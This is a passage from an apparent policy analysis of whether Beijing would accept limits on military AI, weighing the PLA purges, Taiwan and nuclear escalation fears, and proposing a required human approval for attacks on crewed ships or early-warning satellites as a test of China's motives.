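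The purges may have made limits on military AI easier for the leadership to accept for now. The Tribune reports that Ying Yu Lin of Tamkang University in Taiwan thinks Xi's focus on internal control could take priority over major military operations. A leader who does not expect to fight soon gives up less by accepting limits, but if he hoped to be ready later, he would have a reason to refuse permanent ones.

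Taiwan also gives Xi a reason to want some limits, since a mistaken attack by a machine could start a war at a time he had not chosen. Bresnick writes in Lawfare that Chinese strategists seem optimistic about using planning and technology to control the course of a conventional war, but less confident about controlling nuclear escalation. This would explain why Beijing put human control of nuclear weapons in writing in 2024 and left conventional weapons out of its Shenzhen record. A simpler explanation is that Beijing gave up little by making the nuclear promise, because few leaders would want to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

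A proposal between these two cases could help distinguish between the explanations. Washington might ask both sides to require human approval for any attack on a crewed ship or an early-warning satellite, including in a conflict over Taiwan. Such attacks could lead to nuclear war, but a commander might also want to make them very quickly. If Beijing accepted in writing, fear of escalation would seem to matter more to it than speed. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because China might object to another part of the offer, such as how each side would check the other's weapons.
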